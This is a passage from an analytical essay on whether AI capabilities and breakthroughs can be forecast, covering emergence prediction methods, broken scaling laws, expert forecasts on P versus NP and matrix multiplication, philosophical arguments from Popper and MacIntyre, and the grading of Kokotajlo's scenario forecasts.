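5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The value of E there is the forecast for a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used only snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model to predict the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would begin to beat guessing on four benchmarks. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss.

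That small error in loss can mean a large error in model size, because loss falls so slowly as models grow. Snell and colleagues calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 in another family, LLaMA 2, would require going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. By a rough calculation, an error of 0.1 could then mean misjudging the necessary size by a factor of nearly three. They were predicting when LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a set of difficult programming problems, and gave a range of 250 to 500 billion parameters. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check the prediction.

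The method also gives only short notice. On two of the benchmarks, it worked with models trained using about a quarter of the computing power needed for the ability to appear, and on the other two it needed about half. If the computing power of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, that is between six months and a year of warning. OpenAI had predicted some abilities of GPT-4 from models trained with a thousandth of its computing power, which is about five years' growth at the same pace. But those smaller models had already begun to improve at the task.

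### Very rare successes and loss thresholds

Another approach is to look for successes too rare for an ordinary test to find. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on a test of 200 questions with one attempt at each. If researchers let it make 100,000 attempts, they can expect about 20 successes, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Suppose three models, each with ten times the computing power of the last, succeed on 0.002%, 0.02% and 0.2% of attempts. An ordinary test would show no progress, but the trend suggests that the next model will reach about 2%, and the one after it about 20%. The method requires a quick, automatic way to check answers, and it fails if the smaller models never succeed.

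*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies a similar idea to a model already in use. Researchers measure how likely each question in a test set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme value statistics, which describe how records grow as a sample gets larger, to predict the highest probability among the much larger number of questions users will ask. This can forecast how long a company can run a model before the behaviour is likely to appear. The forecast depends on the test questions resembling the ones users later ask, so it could fail if people start using the model in a new way.

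Researchers can also look for a loss threshold. If models of several sizes all gain an ability when their loss falls to about the same value, the scaling law gives the size at which other models should reach it. However, a small error in the threshold leads to a large error in the predicted size, and so in the predicted date. By the scaling law for the Pythia models, if the threshold is 10% below a model's present loss, a similar model would have to be about 3.6 times as large to reach it, but if the true threshold is 15% below, it would have to be seven times as large.

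A threshold is also hard to use to predict when an ability will first appear, because nobody can observe the threshold until some model has crossed it. Fine-tuning weaker models can provide an estimate before then, but the threshold may not hold for models with different training data. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA by their loss on the same sample of text and found that the second version began to beat guessing at a higher loss than the first.

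### Warning signs within a training run

More recent work tries to predict when an ability will appear during the training of a single model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting points. The ability studied was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it develops a component that retrieves information from the previous word or symbol. Howe used the appearance of that component as a sign that induction would follow.

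The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the ability, which appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. Howe used half of the models to set a range 300 steps wide, and the ability arrived within that range in all 15 of the others. A guess at the middle of the full spread could have been off by almost 900 steps, so the alarm was an improvement. A rule based on falling loss put the models in order just as accurately, but its median warning was only 50 steps. Howe then fixed the range in advance and tested it on two new kinds of training run, where it was right for 10 of 10 models in one and 9 of 10 in the other.

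The warning sign was not always reliable. Howe designed an artificial language in which the warning component was useful for other reasons, and prevented ten models from learning induction. The warning still appeared in all ten. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in the behaviour itself, removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule predicted the timing better than a fixed delay, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the time of the warning. These tests used tiny models and an ability whose development researchers already understood. For most abilities that worry planners, nobody knows which component to watch.

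Chance also limits how accurately the timing of a jump can be forecast. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), researchers trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points. The same ability appeared at different times in different copies, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models gained it earlier on average. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so even a formula that predicted the average time perfectly might give the wrong date for that model.

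### A bend that leaves no trace

If forecasters have only the score itself, there may be nothing in it to warn them. A broken scaling law is a formula in which one power law gives way to another. With one bend, it can be written as

error = b x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf),

where x is the model's size or computing power, d is the place where the curve bends, g is the change in slope, and f controls how gradual the bend is. When x is far below d, the large bracket is close to 1 and the error follows the old power law. When x is far above d, the error falls more steeply.

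Suppose that g is 1 and the largest model so far is a tenth of the way to the bend. If f is 1, the bend is gradual, and the error is about 9% below the old trend, which careful measurements might detect. If f is 0.1, the bend is sharp, and the error is below the trend by only about one part in a hundred billion. Even halfway to the bend, the gap is only about 0.01%, far less than the noise in any benchmark. Yet once models are ten times past the bend, the error is about a tenth of the old trend's value in both cases.

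A forecaster with only the early data cannot tell such a curve from one that never bends, whatever statistical method they use. Snell and colleagues' formula is the extreme case, because the score is completely flat below the threshold. Fine-tuning gets around this by producing different measurements. Similarly, a century of transatlantic speed records would have given no sign that missiles were coming, but a graph of rocket range might have given years of warning. The limit applies to forecasts made from a single curve, so a forecaster's best chance is to find another measure that changes earlier.

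### Is a proof of P ≠ NP close?

Mathematicians now disagree about whether they have found such a warning sign. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A computer can quickly check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, but nobody knows a way to find such a group much faster than trying every possible one. Most experts think no fast method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

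Lance Fortnow, who studies the theory of computation, predicted in June 2026 that he would not see a proof settling P versus NP in his lifetime, by people or machines. He argued in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, that there was a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved and the Millennium Prize problems, which include P versus NP. Within months, AI had solved two other Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, fell in September, and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved in November.

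Few people foresaw the timing. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the news asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Under the hypothesis, certain points lie exactly on a line, and AI had already proved that none of them was more than 3/8 away from it. That result was a warning sign, but nobody had a way to use it to predict when a full proof would come.

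Gasarch had similar trouble with the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast methods can approximate the best solution to a problem. He recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) predicting in 2006 that someone would prove it by 2011, and in 2016 that someone would do so by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI published a proof that October, so his 2016 forecast, which he had abandoned by January, was right.

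In late November, Aaronson changed his mind about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. On the 23rd, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wondered whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come the next day, the next month or in a year, and said that nobody knew. That night OpenAI released a proof that no method can multiply large matrices faster than a certain rate, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

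His reason is stronger than a general impression that AI is solving hard problems. Both November results show that no method of a certain kind can do better than some limit. A proof of P ≠ NP would similarly have to show that no fast method can solve problems like the one about Facebook. But each November result covers a narrower class of methods, and Aaronson does not explain how to extend the results.

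The VP ≠ VNP proofs did not change Fortnow's forecast for P versus NP. Before they came out, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had "given up predicting what AI will prove next", though he still thought P versus NP needed techniques that AI would not find by itself. He repeated that forecast after the proofs, on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every possible fast algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good way to do that. A reader of his June post had objected that Turing's proof about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many algorithms and is short. Another replied that ruling out only the fast ones is much harder.

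The two men may also be measuring time differently, one in calendar years and the other in years' worth of research. Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures, 1 in 170 a year, implies about a 16% chance of a solution in thirty years. One of Fortnow's readers argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. At Davidson's rate, a hundred years' worth of work would give about a 45% chance. But the conjectures behind that rate were not chosen for their difficulty, and P versus NP is probably much harder than most of them. Faster research also will not help if a proof requires an idea that AI cannot reach.

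Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow gave a probability. Suppose that Aaronson's "not far" means an even chance of a proof within two years, and that Fortnow's view means a 10% chance within thirty years. After two years without a proof, someone who at first found the two views equally believable should still give Aaronson's about a one-in-three chance of having been right.

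## Can the content of a breakthrough be known before it happens?

Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about when a proof of P ≠ NP will come. They agree about what it would prove, but neither can describe how it would work. A forecaster can therefore know part of a breakthrough's content decades in advance and nothing about the rest. Several philosophers have argued that no method could predict the rest.

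### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against Marxists and others who thought scientific laws let them predict the course of history. The argument has three steps.

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
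3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.

The second step is the controversial one. Suppose a scientist in 1800 had predicted the theory of relativity, equations included, with good reasons for thinking it true. That scientist would already have known relativity, so nobody could have discovered it a century later. Anything we can predict in this way is something we already know, so we can't predict future knowledge. If progress in AI depends on ideas that researchers haven't had yet, the same argument applies to AI.

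In *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, the philosopher David Gordon objects that the second step is true only because of how Popper defines his terms. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there is any. Gordon imagines a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. A well-prepared student might still know them all. Similarly, we might be able to predict much of what later scientists will believe, but Popper wouldn't count it as future knowledge.

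Gordon would bet on more unforeseen discoveries because the past is full of them. This is an inference from the historical record, so Popper's conclusion needs the same kind of evidence as the argument from past surprises. Popper's followers can say only that people have usually failed to foresee advances in AI, not that logic rules out foreseeing the next one.

In a stronger version of the argument, Popper claimed to prove that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because once it has worked them out they are present results. This limits what forecasters can say about their own discoveries, but a teacher can often predict what a pupil will work out next week. Popper answered that a whole society has no such teacher. That is true, but most AI forecasters are trying to predict the work of a few companies, and employees who have used those companies' unreleased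 models already know some of what will surprise the public.

The third step also has a gap because, as Gordon points out, someone who can't foresee every important development may still foresee some. Popper accepted this and said his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. But an outcome can depend on new knowledge and still be fairly predictable. New knowledge helped make solar panels cheaper, yet Farmer and Lafond could put useful limits on future prices without predicting any particular invention.

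### The wheel and the television set

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), illustrated Popper's argument with a story. In the Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. To predict an invention we have to say what it is, which in MacIntyre's view amounts to inventing it.

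The wheel suits this argument because a good description of a wheel is almost a set of instructions for making one. Most inventions are different. Gordon mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted what television would do without understanding how to make a set. MacIntyre's speaker could likewise have predicted a device that would let one person move a load that then took ten people to move, without inventing anything.

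MacIntyre could reply that this prediction leaves out the new idea that makes the wheel an invention. But people who have to prepare for an invention often care more about its effects. A bank that fears AI hackers wants to know whether AI will soon be able to find flaws in the bank's software, and it can start preparing without knowing how a company will train such a model.

Predicting what something will do is harder when the description requires concepts that nobody has. Rescher gives the example of an ancient sword, whose owner couldn't have understood that it contained carbon or conducted electricity. But the owner could have imagined a lamp that needed no oil. Missing concepts seem to make it harder to foresee how future devices will work than what they will do for us, although Kauffman's example of swim bladders shows that some uses are hard to foresee too.

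MacIntyre's argument also leaves out the time between having an idea and making it work. If describing an invention counts as inventing it, then many inventions exist decades before they affect anyone. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs long before 1945. Soon after Soddy, Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote that there was very probably no appreciable subatomic energy to tap. Rescher uses Millikan's mistake to show how badly even the best experts forecast science. But the content of the breakthrough was already in print, so forecasters at the time only had to decide whether to believe Soddy or Millikan.

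### How much detail can a forecast include?

Rescher's position is more moderate than Popper's. He thinks we can predict that scientists will make a discovery, and sometimes even that they will solve a particular problem, but not how they will do it. He also says that, other things being equal, the more detailed a forecast is, the less confident we can be in it. If we estimate that a tree is about 25 feet tall, we can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35. We can be completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards, but that range is too wide to be useful.

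In probability theory, the corresponding rule is that adding a condition can never make a claim more probable:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

For example, someone forecasting next year's AI mathematics might give these probabilities:

- AI will prove an important open conjecture: 99%.
- It will prove one in the theory of computation: 90%.
- It will prove that P ≠ NP: 10%.
- It will prove that P ≠ NP by using geometry: 3%.

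The figures are invented, but any coherent forecaster's figures would stay the same or fall from one line to the next. Knowing the content of a breakthrough is therefore a matter of degree. A forecaster can go some way down the list before the probabilities become too small to use.

The trade-off between detail and confidence holds only for a fixed body of evidence. Someone who fetches a tape measure can give a tree's height to the nearest inch and be more confident than they were in a rough guess. Philosophy alone therefore can't determine how much detail a forecast can include, because that depends on what evidence is available for each question.

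Rescher adds that the most important discoveries are the hardest to predict. This is partly true by definition, since he counts unpredictability as part of a discovery's importance. If importance means effect on the world, nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because physicists expected them for years. Accidental discoveries support him better. While studying cholera in chickens, Louis Pasteur accidentally gave some of them a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill and recovered, and when he later gave them a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. Before the accident, a forecaster could have predicted little more than that studying chicken cholera might lead to something useful.

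He also thinks we can't predict which questions later scientists will ask. That may be true of much of science, but some questions in mathematics stay open for a long time. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so anyone could have described the result of November 2026, though not its proof, more than 160 years early.

### Ranking tasks by their difficulty

Erdil proposes estimating how hard a task is for AI when AI can't yet do it at all, because such tasks have no useful trend to extend. He would base the estimate on the resources of the human brain, the amount of training data available and the effort needed to check whether an answer is good. For tasks AI can already do, he agrees that extending a trend is often the more reliable way to predict how fast it will improve.

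The brain shows what is enough for any mental task that people can do. Erdil lists four requirements:

- about 10¹⁵ calculations per second to run
- about 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is what a brain performs in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years
- as much data as a person takes in while learning over a lifetime
- a learning method that takes up much less than 100 megabytes, since the human genome has to contain it, and that evolution found with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ calculations

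In March 2025, AI companies could meet the first three requirements for most tasks but lacked the learning method. Erdil can therefore put an upper limit on the size of something undiscovered, and on the cost of finding it, without knowing how it works. This fits Rescher's position well.

Erdil also used these limits to estimate a probability. He guessed that AI companies had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ calculations in total, which leaves 15 to 19 factors of ten before they reach 10⁴⁵. He expected them to get through about three of these by 2030. If a good enough method is equally likely to be found within each factor of ten, the chance of finding one by then is between 3/19 and 3/15, or 16% to 20%. He halved 20% to allow for mistakes in the model, then argued that the true figure should be well above 10%, partly because companies can compensate for a worse method with more computing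 power.

Erdil's method is more informative about the content of breakthroughs when he uses it to rank tasks. He expects AI to match people first where it has more data than they do and where the brain has no especially efficient method. Evolution has made people very good at seeing and moving, but not at science. He therefore expected AI to take on scientific reasoning relatively early, although a well-known 2023 study of jobs had treated the need for scientific skill as a reason a task would resist automation.

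Events have so far supported this ranking. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry decades before it proved theorems fit for the best journals, but the laundry folding came later than they expected and the theorems came earlier. Few people foresaw the mathematical progress even shortly beforehand. Todd, who usually expected more from AI than other forecasters, gave only a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027. He thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

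This is only modest evidence for Erdil's method. He wrote about scientific reasoning in general, and by then reasoning models had already made a large leap in mathematics. A guess about which of two abilities will come first has an even chance of being right, but five abilities can come in 120 orders, so a longer ranking would be a much better test. The brain also can't show that a task is possible unless people can do it. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the brain's resources gave no upper limit on what a proof would take.

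### A story about 2026

Another way to forecast content is to write out the future year by year. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did this in his essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he kept looking for the obvious next step. If a model predicts text well, a company can train it to write well and so produce a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself as it works towards a better answer, a technique now called chain of thought. Several models can divide up a job and review each other's work. Kokotajlo called such groups "bureaucracies", and they resemble today's teams of AI agents.

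A long story, like the book in the preface paradox, is almost certain to contain mistakes even if each claim in it is likely to be right. Kokotajlo knew this, and told Collier that he wrote his story to complement ordinary probabilistic forecasts.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The claims about 2022 were the most accurate, with seven of nine right, compared with seven of sixteen for 2024. The individual claims are more informative than these totals, which count a claim as loose as "the hype is building" the same as an exact number.

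| Prediction in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | One of that year's large models, Grok-2, used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to repay its training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion, while training a leading model cost upwards of $100 million |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
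| Useful AI agents appear in 2025, after training on games such as Diplomacy | They appeared in 2025, after training on mathematics, programming and web research |
| New factories begin to ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship help split the internet into separate political systems by 2026 | This didn't happen |

The first two predictions were specific and close to what happened. The prediction about agents resembles the early predictions of television, since Kokotajlo was right about what the agents would do but wrong about how companies would train them. His worst errors were about how people and institutions would respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also finds that the technical forecasts held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Nardo also thinks politics will increasingly determine what happens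 with AI, in which case a good record on technical forecasts will be less useful.

The notes that models write to themselves are a good test of MacIntyre's argument. Kokotajlo described how the technique would work and what it would achieve, so by MacIntyre's standard he was describing an existing invention. That is roughly true, because people had found within months of GPT-3's release that it could reason step by step. He predicted that companies would develop the idea and that it would matter. The first reasoning models didn't appear until September 2024, so a planner who believed him would have had three years' notice.

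### Grading a second scenario

One successful scenario might be luck. If fifty people each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one of them got eight or more right, and that person would become known for foresight. Kokotajlo says that he was lucky with some of the exact years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* declares that he "got it all right" before listing several errors, but its writer, Scott Alexander, isn't neutral, since he was one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on the next scenario.

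*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fairer test, because Kokotajlo already had a reputation when it came out. It describes in detail a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what happened. On the quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that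 revenue later moved further ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Many of the claims without numbers also held up. In the story, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, and the agents struggle to attract many users. OpenAI's advertisement for its agent showed it booking a trip, and few people used the agent. However, the forecasters graded themselves. They admit that some passages they marked correct, such as an account of how companies write down rules for their models, were already true when they published. They also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

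An estimate of the pace, whether this one or the group's later 70–90%, measures how early or late events are, but it can't show whether the scenario predicted the wrong events. *AI 2027* described China bringing its AI companies together into one national effort by mid-2026. According to Nardo, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. Unless China brings them together later, changing the scenario's pace would not make that prediction correct.

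### Allowing for hindsight

Anyone grading old forecasts knows what happened, which makes vague predictions look more precise. Now that teams of AI agents exist, the word "bureaucracies" in a 2021 forecast seems to describe them, but a reader at the time might have pictured several quite different things. Graders can also disagree about the same prediction. Kokotajlo predicted that companies would train no substantially bigger models in 2024. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* lists this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a miss because some bigger models did appear.

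The evaluation tried to allow for easy predictions by rating each one from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend behind it). But the grader assigned these ratings in 2025, in about an hour and mostly by intuition, and it is hard to remember how unlikely something seemed four years earlier. In a better test, other people would rate each prediction's difficulty when it was made and agree then on what would count as a hit.

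Hindsight also makes missed developments look as if someone should have foreseen them. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster regrets overlooking that companies would connect increasingly capable AI to the internet for profit. People worried about AI had spent years discussing whether it could escape from a sealed computer. A reader replied that Sotala and Yampolskiy had written in 2015 about the financial incentive to release such systems, and that Sotala had done so again in 2018. Another reader had bought the 2018 book and read much of it without noticing the argument in chapter 22. In this case, the content was available beforehand, but forecasters missed it or didn't think it important.

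The essay suggests that writing scenarios could help, because a story can expose combinations of events that don't make sense together. Its example is a forecast of the Covid pandemic in which hospitals fill up while everyone keeps going to restaurants. Kokotajlo didn't think to ask how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings until the scenario he was writing reached that point, and he might otherwise never have asked. He predicted that companies would at first make chatbots deny having feelings, and later allow more nuanced answers. He considers the second part of that prediction partly right and partly wrong.

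### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Hindsight is less of a problem when everyone agrees on the question beforehand and the answer is a number, as in matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or eight when n is 2. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven. One can divide a large matrix into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on, and use Strassen's method at every level. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n to the power log₂7, or about n^2.81.

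The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be less than 2, because a computer has to write down all n² entries of the answer. By 2024 researchers had found methods with an exponent of about 2.371, so ω had to be between 2 and about 2.371.

Most experts expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, according to an IFLScience article published before the question was settled. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), the computer scientist Chris Umans said he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and admitted that scientific thinking was hard to distinguish from wishful thinking here. Strassen disagreed, and said "no" five times when a colleague asked him whether 2 was possible.

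The exponent of matrix multiplication turned out to be 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released a method reaching 9/4 in early October, that several researchers soon re-proved the result in their own ways, and that OpenAI proved on 24 November that no method can do better. Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes about 31,600 steps, instead of the 10,000 most experts had hoped for.

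Aaronson had long been sceptical of his colleagues' extreme confidence in 2, though he had no strong argument against it. Suppose that a confident colleague gave 2 a 90% chance, that a sceptic gave it 20%, and that both spread the rest evenly between 2 and 2.371. The sceptic would have given values near 9/4 eight times as much probability as the colleague did, but still only about 2% to the range from 2.245 to 2.255. Even people who doubted 2 didn't have the evidence to pick out the right value.

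Nobody had a good reason to expect that the answer would be a simple fraction, and Aaronson was surprised that it was a rational number at all. Only three fractions with a denominator of five or less lie between 2 and 2.371 (11/5, 9/4 and 7/3), but that list would have helped only someone who already expected a simple fraction.

After OpenAI's October method, forecasters had a reason to consider 9/4, because Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had shown that arguments of the same kind could never go below it. But similar evidence had been misleading before. In 2021 the family of methods behind decades of records seemed nearly exhausted at about 2.37, and Umans correctly said that going much lower would take new methods. Inferring that this limit was the true exponent would have been wrong, even though the same inference from the October limit would have been right.

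MacIntyre's argument applies much better to the proof than to the number. Anyone could have said "9/4" in 1970 without discovering anything. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network is smaller than a separate theorem allows. The value 9/4 comes from a geometric picture in which three equal arms join the corners of a triangle. Anyone who could have explained all this in 1970 would already have had much of the proof.

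Experts were sometimes right about what AI would prove. Most mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, most complexity theorists had believed that VP ≠ VNP, and AI proved both in the same month. Experts had better evidence for the Riemann hypothesis than for an exponent of 2, since computers had checked trillions of the points it describes and found them all on the predicted line.

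## Is a prediction that names no event of any use?

Forecasters can't always name a surprise in advance, because many surprises answer questions that nobody had asked. Fermat's last theorem was different, since mathematicians knew its statement for more than three centuries before anyone proved it. Without a known question, a forecaster may be able to say only that something unexpected will happen in AI. Critics are right that this prediction is trivial or can't fail when it is left that vague, because millions of people have opinions about AI and something will surprise at least one of them next year. But a forecaster can turn it into a prediction that might be wrong, and a planner can sometimes act on it.

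### Making the prediction testable

Cotra's 2023 prediction that many experts would soon be surprised again was too loose to score. A forecaster who wants to make a testable prediction of this kind should write down four things in advance:

- whose forecasts count, such as an expert panel's median answers to twenty questions
- what counts as a surprise, such as a result outside the panel's 90% range
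- the period, such as the whole of 2027
- how many surprises the forecaster expects

Stating the expected number of surprises keeps the prediction from being trivial. If a panel gives calibrated 90% ranges for twenty answers, two will fall outside their ranges on average. If the misses are independent, there is an 88% chance of at least one, so someone who trusts the panel would already expect "at least one surprise". A critic who thinks the panel is overconfident might give each answer a 25% chance of falling outside its range, which raises the average to five misses. Assuming independence, we can calculate the probability of every possible count under either view.

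| Misses out of 20 | Chance if the panel is calibrated | Chance if the critic is right | Odds from this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.5% | 6.7% | 4.3 to 1 for the panel |
| 3 | 19.0% | 13.4% | 1.4 to 1 for the panel |
| 4 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 2.1 to 1 for the critic |
| 5 | 3.2% | 20.2% | 6.3 to 1 for the critic |

One common score is the logarithm of the probability each side gave to what happened. By this score, the critic loses if the panel misses three times or fewer, although three or four misses would be weak evidence for either side. The questions also need to be about different things, or the misses won't be independent and the table won't apply.

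The Brier score suits yes-or-no predictions, such as the 72% chance of at least one surprise in two years, which came from an invented record of eight surprises in twelve years. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 72% forecast scores 0.08 if a surprise comes and 0.52 if none does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If 72% is the true chance, the 72% forecast will score about 0.20 on average. That is only 0.05 better than the 50% forecast, so it would take many such predictions to show which forecast was more accurate.

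Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that somebody, somewhere will be surprised will get an almost perfect Brier score, but so will everyone else who answers the question. We can only tell whether a forecaster knows anything about surprises by comparing their score with a rival's.

None of this works for an outcome that the panel never considered, because the panel gave no range for it. The panel could instead list the kinds of advance it expects and give a probability that any given advance will fit none of them. At the end of the year, people who didn't write the list would judge which of the main advances fitted it. If the panel had said 10% and four in ten didn't fit, its estimate was probably too low.

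### A probability for "none of the above"

Philosophers call this reserved share of probability a catch-all. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every possibility they haven't thought of. To define "everything else", a person would need the complete set of possibilities, which would leave them nothing to discover. Steele and Stefánsson propose a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out.

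Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone deciding whether to go to the beach. This person gives sun a 40% chance and cloud a 40% chance, and keeps 20% for some other weather that they can't bring to mind, which happens to be mist. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the 20% should equal the average probability that the person expects to give this weather once they have thought of it, assuming that nothing else changes. If the person expects to give it 30%, they should keep 30% for it now. This rule extends conservation of expected evidence to possibilities that someone hasn't thought of yet.

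That rule prevents one kind of inconsistency, but it doesn't determine the number. Steele and Stefánsson also argue that rationality sets no general limit on how far probabilities can move when someone thinks of a new possibility. The number has to come from experience, and they suggest that people can learn which situations tend to surprise them, especially new or complicated ones. Turing's method for estimating unseen species can be used to calculate a number from such experience, such as the 25% chance of a new kind in the invented history of forty AI advances.

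A planner also has to decide how good or bad the unlisted outcomes would be. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a proposal to cool the earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. Suppose that the outcomes a government can list have an 80% chance and an average benefit of 10, and that the catch-all has a 20% chance and an average value of *v*. The expected value of going ahead is then

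0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × v,

which is positive only if v is above −40. A government that likes the listed outcomes but still refuses must be treating the unlisted ones as worse than −40 on average, if it is maximizing expected value. It might defend that figure by pointing out that the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were often harmful. Unlisted outcomes can also be good, and people go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film they have never heard of.

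DiGiovanni objects in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the possibilities we know about barely constrain how we should model the ones we don't. One reason is that the possibilities people have thought of may be a biased sample. If v could reasonably be anything from −100 to 20, the expected value of the cooling scheme runs from −12 to 12, and the government can't tell whether to proceed.

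The essay *Unawareness as a computational constraint* replies that we can treat missing possibilities as calculations that nobody has had time to do, which leaves only ordinary uncertainty that probabilities can describe. That may justify using a number, but it doesn't determine which one. DiGiovanni's objection is most damaging for people who want to count all the consequences of an action, however distant. A company planning two years ahead is in a better position, because it can check how often its earlier lists left something out and how much harm each omission did.

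### When the prediction changes a decision

A company that accepts the 72% figure can use it to decide whether to keep a general reserve, such as spare engineers and computing power that it can move to whatever problem arises. Suppose the reserve costs 5 and would save 10 whatever the surprise was. The expected saving is 0.72 × 10, or 7.2, so the company should buy it. For the same price, it could buy a defence against one particular kind of surprise. If there are ten equally likely kinds, that defence has only a 7.2% chance of being useful and an expected saving of 0.72, so it isn't worth buying. All ten defences together would cost 50 and still save only 7.2 on average.

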